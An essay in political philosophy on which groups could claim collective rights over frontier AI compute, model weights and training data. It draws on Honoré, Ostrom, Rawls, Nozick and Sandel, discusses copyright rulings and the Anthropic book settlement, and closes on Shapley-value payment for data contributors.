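# Who may claim collective rights to frontier AI compute and training data

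## What is claimed, and what a collective right contains

A collective claim to AI is a claim that a group of people, and not only its individual members, has a right over some of what goes into the most capable ("frontier") AI systems or what comes out of them. Companies own most of these systems today, decide how to build them and take the profits. People who object to this arrangement have proposed public funds that hold shares in AI firms, models that a government provides at a fixed price, payments to those whose writing the models learned from, and nationalisation. These proposals would give different things to different people for different reasons, so an argument for one often does not support another.

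### From chips and text to a trained model

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training sets the weights. The developer feeds the network examples, and when the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. After enough rounds, the weights capture patterns in the examples that no programmer wrote down. Together the weights are the trained model. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

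Training requires a great deal of compute (chips, the data centres that house them, and running time) and training data (text, images, code, recordings and human ratings). Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The finished model also needs compute for every answer it produces, and developers have lately achieved much of their improvement by using more compute per answer. A model's weights are therefore of little use to someone who has no chips to run them on.

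The political theorist Markus Furendal points out in *Collective ownership of AI* (2024) that AI in the broadest sense is a set of mathematical and statistical methods, which are poor candidates even for intellectual property. No one owns machine learning, but an inventor can patent a particular system, and the language model GPT-4 is arguably the property of OpenAI, which may license it as it sees fit. To assess the claim that "AI belongs to everyone", we therefore need to know what "AI" refers to. It might be the weights of a named model, a building full of chips, a collection of text, or shares in a company that has all of these.

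### The four parts of a claim

In every collective claim, a group asserts a right over an asset on some ground. Suppose the speakers of a small language record their conversations, and a company trains a speech model on the recordings. The speakers demand five per cent of the model's revenue, arguing that the model would not exist without their recordings. The group is the speakers, the right is a share of income, the asset is the trained model, and the ground is that they supplied the recordings.

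Changing the ground of the claim can change both what is claimed and who may claim it. If the complaint is that local courts will use the model to transcribe testimony, and that its errors could send people to prison, that is a reason for a say over where the company deploys the model, but not for a five per cent share. The group would then include everyone who might appear in those courts, even people who recorded nothing, and exclude speakers who emigrated. If national taxes paid for the data centre, the natural claimants are the taxpayers, or perhaps the citizens, most of whom don't know a word of the language.

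A claim can also shift from one asset to another. Having made the recordings is a fairly direct ground for a right over them, but a less direct ground for a right over the weights, which also depend on the company's engineering and very likely on other people's data. A claim can fail for this reason even when the group is real, the right is familiar and the ground is true.

### Ownership as a bundle

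"Ownership" covers several rights at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) credits the legal scholar A. M. Honoré with the view that an owner has a bundle of rights that varies from case to case. Honoré's list includes the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage it (including deciding who else may use it), take the income from it and dispose of it.

In *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, the political scientists Schlager and Ostrom separated five rights that people hold over fisheries and similar resources: access (entering), withdrawal (taking the fish), management (making the rules of use), exclusion (deciding who may enter) and alienation (selling or leasing the rights of management and exclusion). People can hold some of these rights without the others. Salmon fishers in Alaska held permits that they could sell, but had no direct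 part in setting the rules. On the island of Jambudwip in the Bay of Bengal, fishers decided among themselves where each crew could set its nets, but had no power to keep newcomers out. Schlager and Ostrom put the most emphasis on the difference between exercising a right and helping to define it.

The three things that people most often demand from AI on behalf of the public fall in different parts of the bundle.

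A dividend is a right to income. The usual grounds are that the group contributed to the asset, or that the asset draws on something to which everyone had a prior claim. The philosopher Hillel Steiner's proposal for land, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, rests on the second ground. Each landowner pays the rental value of the bare site into a fund, which could then go to everyone in equal shares, but still decides what to build. Furendal also separates income from control in the case of AI. The argument from fair compensation may show that companies should share their gains, but a tax-funded basic income might satisfy it while leaving the companies in private hands.

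Guaranteed access is a right to use, and the natural argument for it is need or equal opportunity. It is doubtful that such a right amounts to ownership. The philosopher Mathias Risse holds that humanity owns the earth in common, in the sense that each person may use its original resources to meet basic needs. Abizadeh (2013), in *A Critique of the “Common Ownership of the Earth” Thesis*, replies that ownership normally includes much more than use, and that Risse has really described a moral limit on any system of property, including private property. The same reply applies to AI. If what people need is a capable model they can afford, a government could require companies to offer one without changing who owns anything.

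A vote on deployment is a right to manage, and by itself it brings no income. An ordinary private owner doesn't owe anyone such a vote. The owner of a steel factory, for example, may close it even if the closure badly hurts the town. The argument for a vote has to be that people should have a say in decisions that govern their lives, which is how Furendal, following the political scientist Robert Dahl, extends democracy from the state to the firm. This argument doesn't depend on contribution, so someone who has never posted online has as good a claim to the vote as a prolific blogger.

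Some theorists treat property as a single relation between a person and a thing rather than a bundle of rights. Most of those who accept the bundle still regard the right to exclude as its core. On that view, a citizen who receives an AI dividend is a beneficiary, not an owner. The label makes little difference to whether the dividend is owed, since one can argue for each right separately, but it does matter in politics. Furendal notes that many people resent redistribution as a seizure of what is theirs, and that a payment to part-owners might avoid the resentment that a tax provokes.

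### Four ways for a group to own a pasture

The word "collective" is as loose as "ownership". For example, ten households might together have a right to a pasture that can feed a hundred cows.

Under common ownership, any household may graze its cows on the pasture and none may shut another out. Any rules, such as a limit of ten cows each, are meant to keep access fair and the grass alive. A household benefits only through its own cows, so one without cows gets nothing. A model with published weights is a bit like this. Everyone may use it, but a firm with a data centre will get far more from it than a teacher with a laptop.

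Under joint ownership, the ten households decide together how the field is used. A household may graze a cow there only if the group allows it, either directly or through a procedure they have all agreed on. They could also lease the whole field to a dairy and split the rent. Joint ownership doesn't require unanimity, which would let one household keep the field empty. Applied to the whole planet, a unanimity rule would be absurd because, as Abizadeh says, a person would need the consent of every other human being before using what she needs to live. Abizadeh suggests majority rule instead, perhaps limited by individual rights of use. Any workable proposal for joint control of something as widely produced as web text would also have to do without unanimity.

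The households could instead divide the pasture into ten equal shares, each of them private property. But one end is wet and the other dry, which makes an equal share hard to define. Risse thinks equal division of the earth fails because there is no measure of value; Abizadeh answers that people can often tell which of two divisions is more equal without an exact measure. Owners can also sell their shares, and after thirty years one household may own the whole pasture. For AI, this later problem is the more likely one. Giving every citizen tradable stock in AI companies would run the same risk, whereas a public fund that keeps the stock and votes it by a democratic procedure is closer to joint ownership.

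Finally, the state may hold the title. A ministry sets the grazing fee, the households become the state's tenants, and the money goes to a treasury that serves millions of people who have never seen the field. This expands the claimant group from ten households to a nation without any argument for the change. A public title also does not guarantee public control. Furendal warns that where the state is undemocratic, a small elite can exploit what nominally belongs to everyone. *Private and Common Property Rights* (Ostrom, 2000) describes how many developing countries nationalised forests and fisheries that local users had managed. The governments lacked the money and staff to monitor these resources, and so in effect opened them to everyone.

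### Rival and excludable assets

Unlike grass eaten from a shared pasture, text is still there after one company copies it. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep people from using it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) classes compute with ordinary private goods, which are both rival and excludable, because a chip has a finite capacity and whoever has it can cut off other users. Data and algorithms are different, and their classification depends largely on whether anyone has published them.

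| Asset | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | No | Hardly, once it is online |
| Private data set | No | Yes, while the holder keeps it secret |
| Chip | Yes | Yes |
| Running time | Yes: two jobs cannot use the same capacity at once | Yes: the provider can refuse a customer |
| Published weights | No | No: nobody can recall the copies |
| Secret weights | No | Yes, barring theft or a leak |

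Compute is a rival asset. Running time given to one group is unavailable to others, so a group that claims it has to explain why its members should come before other users. Training data is non-rival, and because people still have their data after it is copied, their complaint has to be about income, control, or how the copying affects them afterwards.

A right to income from a resource is worth less when people can't be excluded from using it. It is hard to collect a fee on weights that anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that advanced models with published weights tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. If that gap holds, a right to income from one particular secret model would lose value as openly available models catch up, and a group that wants lasting income would do better with a stake in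 the chips or the companies.

### The resource and the institution

People who want AI data or compute held for everyone often call them a "commons", and the standard vocabulary for commons comes from Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. Ostrom objected to the phrase "common property resource" because it confuses a kind of good with a way of governing it. A common-pool resource is a good that is hard to keep people from using, and each person's use leaves less for others. A property regime is an arrangement for governing a good. A fishery is a common-pool resource whether a village, a company, a state or nobody owns it, so classifying it as one doesn't settle who should own it.

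Ostrom also separated common property, where the members of a definite group may exclude outsiders, from open access, where nobody may exclude anyone. The "tragedy of the commons", in which herders ruin a pasture by each adding one more animal, describes open access. She further distinguished a resource system, such as a lake, from the units that people draw from it, such as fish. Her examples include a mainframe computer and its processing units, which are quite similar to a data centre and its running time. Separate rules govern who may use the system and how much they may take.

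Read strictly, the definition covers almost nothing in the table, because chips are too easy to guard and text doesn't run out. Advocates of an AI commons have responded by widening it. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski (2022), in *Data Commons Primer*, argue that misuse of personal data depletes people's willingness to share more. They also distinguish the thesis that data are a commons by nature from the thesis that data should become one, and endorse both. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the scarcity is in upkeep. Copying a data set doesn't use it up, but curating, documenting and hosting it take labour and capacity that can run short. Both points are fair, but they establish only that somebody has to look after the resource under some rules, not that its makers or the public have a right to it.

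Garrido-Merchán then builds a taxonomy of what such care could look like. It crosses five layers of AI (data, compute, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy) with eight functions that Ostrom found in long-lived commons, including clear boundaries, collective choice of rules, monitoring and graduated penalties. Any real institution can be placed in the resulting grid of forty cells. The National AI Research Resource, a United States programme that gives researchers access to computing power and data, counts as a "quasi-commons" because administrators, not users, decide who is eligible and how much each receives. Publishing a model's weights is not enough to create a commons either, since the developer can keep the data and chips behind the model closed. The closest to a full example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that an open scientific collaboration trained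 on a public supercomputer.

The grid helps distinguish a governed commons from a free download, but it classifies arrangements for a claimant group that has already been defined. The first of Ostrom's functions is a clear boundary around the people entitled to use the resource. A fishing village can usually draw that boundary, but it is much harder to draw for data about nearly everyone. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski name choosing the right community as a key challenge for collective rights in data.

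## Natural talents as a common asset, and whose asset they would be

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls suggested that a just society would treat the distribution of its members' natural talents as a common asset. Robert Nozick answered in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people's talents are their own. Michael Sandel, in *Possession, Desert, and Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), asked why people's talents should belong to their society even if they don't belong to the people who have them. Similarly, anyone who argues that compute and training data belong to their community because AI companies did not earn all of it has to explain why that community is the rightful owner.

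### Undeserved talents

Rawls's argument starts from luck. A child with perfect pitch did nothing to get it, or to be born to parents who owned a piano. Rawls thinks that even the character that makes someone practise depends in large part on a fortunate upbringing, for which the child can't claim credit.

Rawls treats nature's distribution of abilities as a fact rather than an injustice, and thinks justice concerns what institutions do with it. An aristocracy uses accidents of birth to decide who rules. A society could instead try to cancel out the effects of these accidents, for instance by spending most of its school budget on the slowest learners. Rawls would rather let gifted people profit from their gifts, but only on terms that also improve the position of the less fortunate. If training the best students does the most for the poor in the long run, society may spend more on those students.

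This is the difference principle, which permits inequalities of income and wealth only when they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls writes that accepting it amounts to agreeing to "regard the distribution of natural talents as a common asset". Kernohan (1990), in *Rawls and the Collective Ownership of Natural Abilities*, points to a second passage in the book, where Rawls calls the distribution a "collective asset".

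### The difference principle with two people

Sandel, in *Justice*, explains the principle with doctors and bus drivers. Higher pay for doctors is acceptable if it gives the poor better access to health care. To put numbers on this, suppose that a society has only two members: Ana, a gifted surgeon, and Ben, who drives a bus. Ana will train for longer and operate more often if it pays, and taxes on her earnings raise Ben's income. These are invented yearly incomes after tax, in thousands of dollars:

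| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| A bonus for surgery, fairly high tax | 70 | 55 | 125 |
| A bonus for surgery, low tax | 130 | 45 | 175 |

The principle selects the middle row because Ben, who has the least, does better there than in either of the others. Someone who cared only about the total would choose the last row, and a strict egalitarian would choose the first. The last row fails, even though it leaves Ben better off than equal incomes would, because another arrangement would help him more.

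In a society of millions, "the least advantaged" means whoever has the lowest income and wealth. Rawls later defended this against Derek Parfit's example of three possible constitutions for India in 1800. Under the first, Indians and British have 100 each. Under the second, Indians have 120 and the British 110. Under the third, Indians have 115 and the British 140. The difference principle selects the third because its worst-off group has the most, 115, although the Indians would have more under the second. Rawls thought the example unrealistic, but his answer to the Indians was that the principle favors whoever is worst off rather than any named group.

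The example assumes that Indians and British belong to one society, so we should compare their shares. If India is a society of its own, the British figures are irrelevant and the second constitution is better. Rawls doesn't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow that we have to know who belongs to the society before we can apply the difference principle, and that we cannot use the principle to decide that.

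His official argument has the same gap. Rawls says that his remarks about luck are not strictly an argument for the principle. He argues for it with a thought experiment, the original position, in which people choose rules for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their talents, wealth and aims. Since anyone might turn out to be Ben, Rawls thinks they would choose the rule that is best for Ben. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that only someone with an extreme aversion to risk would do so. Such a person would rather have seven billion people live on $366 a year than have one live on $365 and all the others on $80,000. Rawls's general reply to invented numbers is that practicable policies differ by small steps, so a society with fair opportunities wouldn't face such stark choices. But even if he is right, the veil only hides the choosers' identities and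 doesn't determine who gets to choose. Rawls includes the members of a single society, and Charles Beitz later argued for including everyone in the world.

### Nozick: undeserved, but still mine

Most people did nothing to deserve their two working kidneys, but that alone doesn't make the spare one available to others. Nozick argues similarly that people can be entitled to what they have, including their talents, without deserving it, as long as they didn't violate anyone's rights in getting it. They are also entitled to what they make with it, if they violate no one's rights in the process. He denies that the things underlying a claim of desert must themselves be "deserved, all the way down". He adds that if nothing of moral importance could rest on luck, no person could matter, since luck decided which sperm reached the egg.

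Fried (2011), in *The Unwritten Theory of Justice*, reports that libertarians generally accuse Rawls of conflating whether people deserve their endowments with whether they may keep them and decide how to use them. People could have the right to keep and control their endowments even if they don't deserve them.

Nozick also argues that the premise about luck defeats one defence of Ana's income, that she deserves her talent and therefore whatever it earns, without showing that inequality is wrong. To show that, Rawls would need a further premise, perhaps that incomes should be equal unless there is a good reason for a difference, and Nozick sees no argument for it. Someone who goes to one cinema rather than the one next door treats the two owners differently but doesn't owe the second owner an explanation. A government does owe its citizens an explanation for treating them differently, but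 in a free society most incomes come from millions of separate choices by people spending their own money.

Nozick's own argument also has a weak step. It may be obvious that Ana's skill is hers, but her income also depends on a hospital, a licensing system and what patients can pay. Being entitled to the skill doesn't obviously entitle her to everything it earns under a particular set of rules. Nozick admits that someone who thinks others have a right to part of what a talent produces will reject his premise.

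In *Luck Egalitarianism or Self-Ownership?*, Reynolds suggests that Rawls and Nozick each rely on a respectable intuition. If a restaurant gives six friends a leftover pizza with six slices, each should get one slice. If one of five friends finds a twenty-dollar bill on the pavement, it isn't obvious that she must give each of the others four dollars. Rawls thinks of talents as more like the pizza, and Nozick thinks of them as more like the bill. Reynolds concludes that reasonable people can hold either view, so neither can serve as the agreed starting point of a liberal society. That seems right, but both examples assume a fixed group of friends and don't address whether anyone outside it has a claim.

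Nozick's other objection is about respect for persons. Rawls had criticised utilitarians for being willing to sacrifice some people to increase total welfare, as if a society were one large person. Nozick argues that Rawls is open to the same criticism. If Ana's abilities are a resource for improving Ben's life, then society is using Ana as a means. Rawls might reply that society uses only her talents. Nozick answers that this works only if we distinguish very sharply between people and their talents, and he doubts that much of a person is left once we do.

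He adds the practical worry that, if talents were public assets, a person who neglected hers would be wasting public property. Suppose Ana wants to give up surgery to paint. Could the state tax her on what she would have earned as a surgeon? Rawls says no, because basic liberties, including the freedom to choose one's work, take priority over the difference principle. This is a good answer, but it means that society may not use the "common asset" without its bearer's consent, so society's claim to it is already weaker than ordinary ownership.

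### Sandel's missing owner

Sandel agrees with Nozick that the argument for treating natural talents as a common asset is flawed, but thinks the flaw is that it lacks a community. We can reconstruct his argument in six steps.

1. To deny that Ana has a special claim to her talent, Rawls has to treat the talent as something she happens to have, and not as part of who she is.
2. Suppose that he is right. It follows that Ana, as an individual, does not deserve her talent. It does not follow that anybody else does. The talent might be, in a phrase of Sandel's that Reynolds quotes, "nobody's assets".
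3. The argument from luck also counts against society. It is an accident that the talent is in Ana, but it is equally an accident that it is in Canada. If being accidental defeats her claim, it defeats Canada's as well.
4. Sharing her talent therefore needs a further ground. There would have to be what Sandel calls a "wider subject of possession", a group that already owns what its members carry. If Ana belongs to this group in a deep enough way, Nozick's complaint also goes away, because those who benefit are part of the same "we" and society isn't using her for the ends of others.
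5. Rawls can't appeal to such a group. The people in his theory are individuals first, and enter communities by choosing to. Sandel concludes that we cannot be persons of the kind that Rawls describes and also be persons for whom the difference principle is a principle of justice.
6. Even if there is a wider owner, someone has to say which group it is. Rawls speaks of society. He doesn't identify a community that owned the talents beforehand, and he doesn't argue that it would be the nation.

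*The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self* (Sandel, 1984) gives a shorter version of the argument, in which the step from "only accidentally mine" to "common" is "without warrant". Sandel adds that the failure of an individual's claim doesn't give everyone in the world a collective one. A claim on behalf of all humanity therefore needs an argument just as much as a claim on behalf of Canada does.

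Sandel makes a parallel criticism of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's defense of affirmative action, according to a review of Sandel's book in *Partisan Review* (1984). Dworkin argued that no applicant has a right to be judged on merit alone, and he assumed that policy should serve the general good where no individual right stands in the way. Sandel asks why society's ends should automatically prevail, since one person's lack of a right does not by itself give everyone else one.

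On Sandel's view, shared identity would fill the gap. People who recognise that a group made them who they are will regard their abilities as in some sense the group's, and will see sharing the proceeds as contributing to a common project. He is unsure whether the United States is such a community. *Partisan Review* finds his uncertainty puzzling, since most Americans plainly don't think the nation owns their abilities. They are more likely to feel such a tie to a neighbourhood, a church or an ethnic group. If redistribution were fair only among people who feel such ties, it would be hardest to justify in divided societies, where the poor need it most.

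I think this is a strong objection to Sandel's remedy, because Ben's claim to health care shouldn't depend on how warmly Ana feels about him, but it doesn't refute Sandel's diagnosis.

The diagnosis also does not depend on his theory of the self, which philosophers still dispute. *Reassessing the Self* (Barman and Panda, 2025) defends Rawls's picture of the person against him. If this defense succeeds, step 5 fails, but steps 2 and 3 still hold because they require only that "not hers" and "ours" be different claims.

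### What Rawls and Kernohan make of "asset"

In a later restatement of his theory, Rawls clarified that people who accept the difference principle act as if they had agreed to regard the distribution of talents as a common asset. He had not said that the distribution *is* a common asset, since that would presuppose a principle of ownership that his theory doesn't contain. The distribution here means the differences between people. The talents themselves belong to the people who have them, and the basic liberties protect them.

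Rawls uses an orchestra to illustrate why differences between people could be valuable to everyone. He imagines musicians who could each have learned any instrument equally well. By specialising, they can together play a symphony that none of them could play alone. They all benefit from the variety of skills, but the orchestra doesn't own any player's abilities.

This removes the worry that the state could tax Ana for painting. It also answers part of Sandel's argument, because if Ana's talent never passes to society, there is no need to explain how society acquired it. But we still need to know who counts as a member of the society, as we would for an orchestra. For Rawls, the members are the citizens who cooperate under the same basic institutions from one generation to the next, so membership rests on cooperation instead of prior ownership. Nearly everyone who makes or buys a computer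 cooperates with people in other countries, which raises the question of whether those people should count too.

People who borrow Rawls's phrase "common asset" also tend to miss that, in the restatement, it describes what accepting the difference principle involves. He says explicitly that the principle does not follow from common ownership as a separate premise. Someone who argues that we should share a thing's benefits because it is a common asset has therefore reversed the order of Rawls's argument.

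Kernohan notes that "asset" can mean either a possession or a useful quality, as when a manager calls a cheerful receptionist an asset to the firm. The second sense is fairly recent. Fowler's *Modern English Usage* complained about it in 1926, and the *Concise Oxford Dictionary* labelled it improper in its fourth edition and colloquial in its fifth before accepting it by the seventh. In the second sense, Ana's skill can be an asset to Canada without being Canada's property.

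Kernohan also draws on Honoré's bundle of rights, which helps to show how little the difference principle would affect Ana's rights over her talents. She still decides whether to operate, where to work and what to specialise in. Nobody else may possess her abilities or transfer them. The tax takes only part of the income from them. If this is collective ownership, it covers only a fraction of one right in the bundle. The comparison with talents would therefore not support a group's claim to manage an asset, for example by voting on how its holder may use it.

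### From talents to chips and weights

Rawls, Nozick and Sandel wrote about people's abilities, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from their arguments. Some parts of those arguments apply to AI much better than others.

Nozick's complaint about using people as means is much weaker against claims to things outside the person, which published theories of justice already separate from talents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts four of these theories by which differences between people they adjust for. Rawls's theory adjusts for differences in preferences, abilities and land, and Dworkin's for abilities and land. The common-ownership theories of Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne adjust only for land and leave people the full use of their abilities, while Nozick's theory adjusts for none of the three. So someone can believe that Ana's skill is entirely her own and still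 think that everyone has a claim to the ground under her hospital.

Chips and model weights, like land, are external to people, whereas talents are part of them. Fried quotes the libertarian Loren Lomasky's view that accidents of birth gain moral weight once they are "intimately attached" to the lives people lead. A rack of processors is not attached to anyone's life in this way. A government that took a tenth of a data centre's running time might wrong the company's shareholders, but it wouldn't be treating their characters or bodies as a public resource.

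The inference doesn't extend to everything that goes into a model. Engineers are people, so owning the weights would give the public no right to their labour. Some training data is also much more closely tied to a person than a chip is. A voice recording or years of private messages may be more personal than many talents.

But the premise about luck fits AI badly. Nobody made Ana's talent or paid for it, whereas thousands of people designed and built the chips, and investors paid for the training run. Nozick made this point about goods in general. He wrote that if things fell from heaven like manna, it would be reasonable to ask how to divide them, but things come into the world already attached to the people who made them or agreed to buy them. Rawls is surprisingly close to him here, saying that it is natural to divide a stock of goods by need or desire when the recipients did not produce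 the goods and nobody has a prior claim. It is a short inference from these remarks that a frontier model is not like manna.

A Rawlsian could reply that luck enters one step earlier. The engineers did not deserve their aptitude for mathematics, and the founders did not deserve to grow up near people with money to invest. This is true, but it is equally true of pop stars and dentists. If the argument works, it supports a public claim on high incomes from any source, including those from AI, but no special claim on AI itself.

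The difference principle also doesn't favour public ownership as such. Rawls applies it to a society's main institutions taken together, and holds that we can't judge a distribution in isolation from the system that produced it. Suppose private AI companies under a heavy tax would leave the poorest households with $24,000 a year, and a state-owned company would leave them with $21,000 because it builds worse models. The principle then favours private ownership. If the figures were reversed, it would favour the state company. The result depends on economics, and we can reach it without deciding whose asset the model is.

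Nozick's objection from entitlement may be even stronger for AI than for talents, because the companies can point to work and payment as well as possession. But the objection holds only if the holder violated no one's rights along the way. If a company trained its model on text that it had no right to copy, then by Nozick's own standards its title is defective and it owes compensation to the people whose rights it violated. A novelist whose books the company copied illegally would have a claim, but her neighbour, who has never written anything, would not. Illegal copying therefore supports a claim by the public only if it violated the public's own rights.

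Sandel's gap remains. Suppose that a company in California trains a model in Texas, on chips made in Taiwan, with text from nearly every country, and that everyone, including the company, agrees it doesn't deserve all of the proceeds. Californians could claim a share, and so could Americans, Taiwanese chip workers, the people who wrote the text and humanity as a whole. Each group can truthfully tell the company "this is not yours alone", but that doesn't support its claim over any other group's. The company happens to pay its taxes in the United States, much as Ana happens to be in Canada.

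The option that Sandel calls "nobody's assets" also has more practical consequences for AI than for talents. Ana still has her skill even if it belongs to nobody, so little changes. But if model weights belong to nobody, presumably anyone may copy them, which a university would welcome and a government might fear. Chips that belong to nobody go to whoever gets to them first. A group that wants a share therefore has to show why it is entitled to one, as well as defeat the company's claim.

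Some groups can show that they contributed to AI. Ben did nothing to give Ana her steady hands, but millions of people wrote the text that models learn from, and taxpayers financed some of the research. Unlike the argument from luck, these contributions identify who might have a claim. But they identify different groups, neither of which is automatically a nation or the human race. A group that claims a model because it helped make it may also have to accept responsibility for harm as well as income. *Partisan Review* asks whether a community that shares in a person's achievements also shares in his "failures, mistakes, and crimes." Similarly, if a model helped someone empty a bank's accounts, the bank could ask the model's part-owners whether they share responsibility for the theft.

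## Training data as the property or labour of individuals

The simplest ground for a claim on AI is that the people who made the training data should get something for it. If a company trains a model on a woman's textbook, it ought to pay her for using her work, as a publisher would. Her claim doesn't depend on a theory of what society owes its members. But it is hers alone, so a group that relies on this ground has only the sum of its members' claims.

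The argument has two versions. If the textbook is her property, the company needs her permission to copy it. If writing it was labour that the company now profits from, the company owes her something like a wage, whether or not the law lets her own the text. Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed in 2018 that companies pay for data as labour. The idea is also called "data dignity". RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl started, sums it up in *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) as compensation and a voice for the people who produce data.

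### Pictures, forum answers and traces

The digital artist Greg Rutkowski had for years uploaded fantasy pictures with a detailed description of each. The descriptions made the pictures unusually useful for training image generators, and in 2022 users noticed that the generators often imitated his style. His claim is about as strong as a contributor's can be, because we know he made the pictures, he made them on purpose, and his influence on the product is visible. Furendal thinks licences could deal with such cases without changing who owns the models. Adobe has already bought short videos of people walking or opening doors to train a video generator. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* goes further, proposing a "learnright", a new exclusive right to license works for AI training.

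Answers on internet forums are a harder case. Programmers have answered each other's questions on Stack Overflow since 2008, and the company recently sold AI developers access to the answers. When contributors complained, the company pointed to a clause in its terms of service that made their answers its property. Furendal replies that many contributors agreed to the clause without knowing that anyone would use their answers this way.

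His reply shows that their consent was poorly informed, but it may not show that they still own the answers. Someone who sells a field can't usually take it back when the buyer finds oil. But the seller negotiated a price, whereas the programmers wrote for free, to help other programmers, on terms they could only accept or refuse. Their labour was real and they have a reasonable complaint about how the company treated them, but their property claim is weak unless a court sets the contract aside.

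Individuals have the weakest claim to what Shoshana Zuboff calls "behavioural surplus", the clicks, locations and other by-products of using digital devices. These are hard to call labour, since nobody set out to produce them, and the law generally doesn't let people own facts about themselves. People do have an interest in privacy. Botero Arcila's *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* describes how Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 because it thought OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on that scale. But privacy rights mainly let people refuse to have their data used, and a company that respects a refusal owes no royalty. The sums are also small. Furendal reports that most people who sell their data through specialised companies can earn only 5 to 15 dollars a month.

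### What courts have decided

In the United States, an author's legal claim depends mostly on "fair use", which allows some copying without permission, for instance for criticism or news coverage. A copy that could replace the original in the market is less likely to qualify. The journalist Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of 5 November 2026, the courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted works.

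Federal trial courts ruled on whether AI training is fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both in June 2025. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, the two decisions addressed different uses on different evidence, so later cases will depend on their own facts.

The first appeals court to decide a case on AI training ruled against the AI company. Ross Intelligence had built a tool that let lawyers ask legal questions and receive relevant passages from court opinions, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains. Ross trained it on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson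 Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports.

Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the reasoning also threatens chatbot makers. Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The court specified that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in the pending cases almost immediately.

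Thomson Reuters, not the editors who wrote the headnotes, won that case. Copyright protects its holder, often an employer or a publisher, so even a complete victory for copyright holders would leave many of the people who did the work with nothing beyond the salaries they had already earned.

### Three thousand dollars a book

The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in 2024. Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books wasn't illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the settlement covers more than 482,000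 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them.

The Anthropic copyright settlement pays about $3,000 per book, before lawyers' fees and other costs. Only legal or beneficial owners of the copyright in a book on the settlement's list qualify. The claim concerned "downloading works in two allegedly pirated online datasets", Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. The official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, gave the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected date of the first payments, which cover about 70 per cent of each award.

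The settlement pays $3,000 a book because Anthropic pirated the books, so the sum doesn't measure what a book is worth as training data. If Anthropic had bought a copy of a novel and scanned it, the model would have learned just as much, and the novelist would have no claim under the settlement. The payment is also the same for a slim book of poems as for a thousand-page history, regardless of how much either contributed to the model.

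The figure also depends on what might have happened at trial. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) points out that a court would have had discretion to cut damages to $200 per work. At that rate the same 482,000 books would have cost Anthropic about $96 million, although Claude had learned just as much from them. The firm expects plaintiffs in other cases to start negotiations at $3,000, so that may become a customary price even though nobody derived it from the value of the books.

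### Two overlapping archives

Paying for contributions would require measuring them. Suppose two archives of medical papers overlap heavily. A model trained on either alone is worth $6 million, and a model trained on both is worth $8 million.

Each archive could be paid what the company would lose if that archive withdrew. This is only 2, because the other archive covers most of the same ground. The company would then keep 4 of the 8, although it would have no model without the archives. Paying each archive what it yields alone doesn't work either, since the total would be 12, more than the 8 available.

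The Shapley value avoids both problems. To calculate it, we imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average each contributor's additions over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | First archive adds | Second archive adds |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 6 | 2 |
| Second, then first | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

In general, let v(S) be the value of a model trained on the data of a group S, and let n be the number of contributors. The share of contributor i is the sum, over every group S that leaves i out, of

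|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole value; contributors who would add the same to every group get equal shares; a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing; and when we add the values of two models, each contributor's share of the combined value is the sum of their shares in each model.

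*A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) lists a dozen studies that use the Shapley value to divide revenue among data sellers. *Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) applies the method to the profits that companies make from their users' data, such as advertising profits. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), a start-up called Parallel estimates Shapley values to pay publishers whose work AI agents use.

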